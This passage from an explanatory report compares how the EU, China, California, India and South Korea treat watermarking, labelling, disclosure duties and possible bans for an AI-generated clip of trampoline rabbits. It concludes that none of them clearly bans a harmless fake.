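### The systems compared

Applied to a new clip of trampoline rabbits from a large hosted generator, the rules come out like this:

| | Hidden mark from the developer | Visible mark | Duty on the person who posts | Ban on the clip |
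|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Required | Required if the poster is a professional | Professionals must disclose | No |
| China | Required | Required, unless the user asks for a copy without it | Everyone must declare and label | No, unless it counts as fake news |
| California | Required | The user's choice | None | No |
| India | Required where feasible | Required | Users must declare it on large platforms | Unlikely, but the wording is broad |
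| South Korea | Not specifically required | Clear notice or label required | None | No |

China has the broadest rules, because they apply to the generator, the platform and everyone who publishes the clip. California requires the least of the person posting but will soon require more of platforms than Article 50 does. The EU is between them, with a strict duty on developers and a large exemption for amateurs.

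None of these legal systems clearly bans a harmless fake just for being fake. The penalties for hoaxes mostly also require something like a false alarm, a diverted search or a claim to be reporting the news. A developer that marks its output properly can therefore make the rabbits in all five places, though with some legal doubt in India. Refusing to make them would be the developer's own policy.
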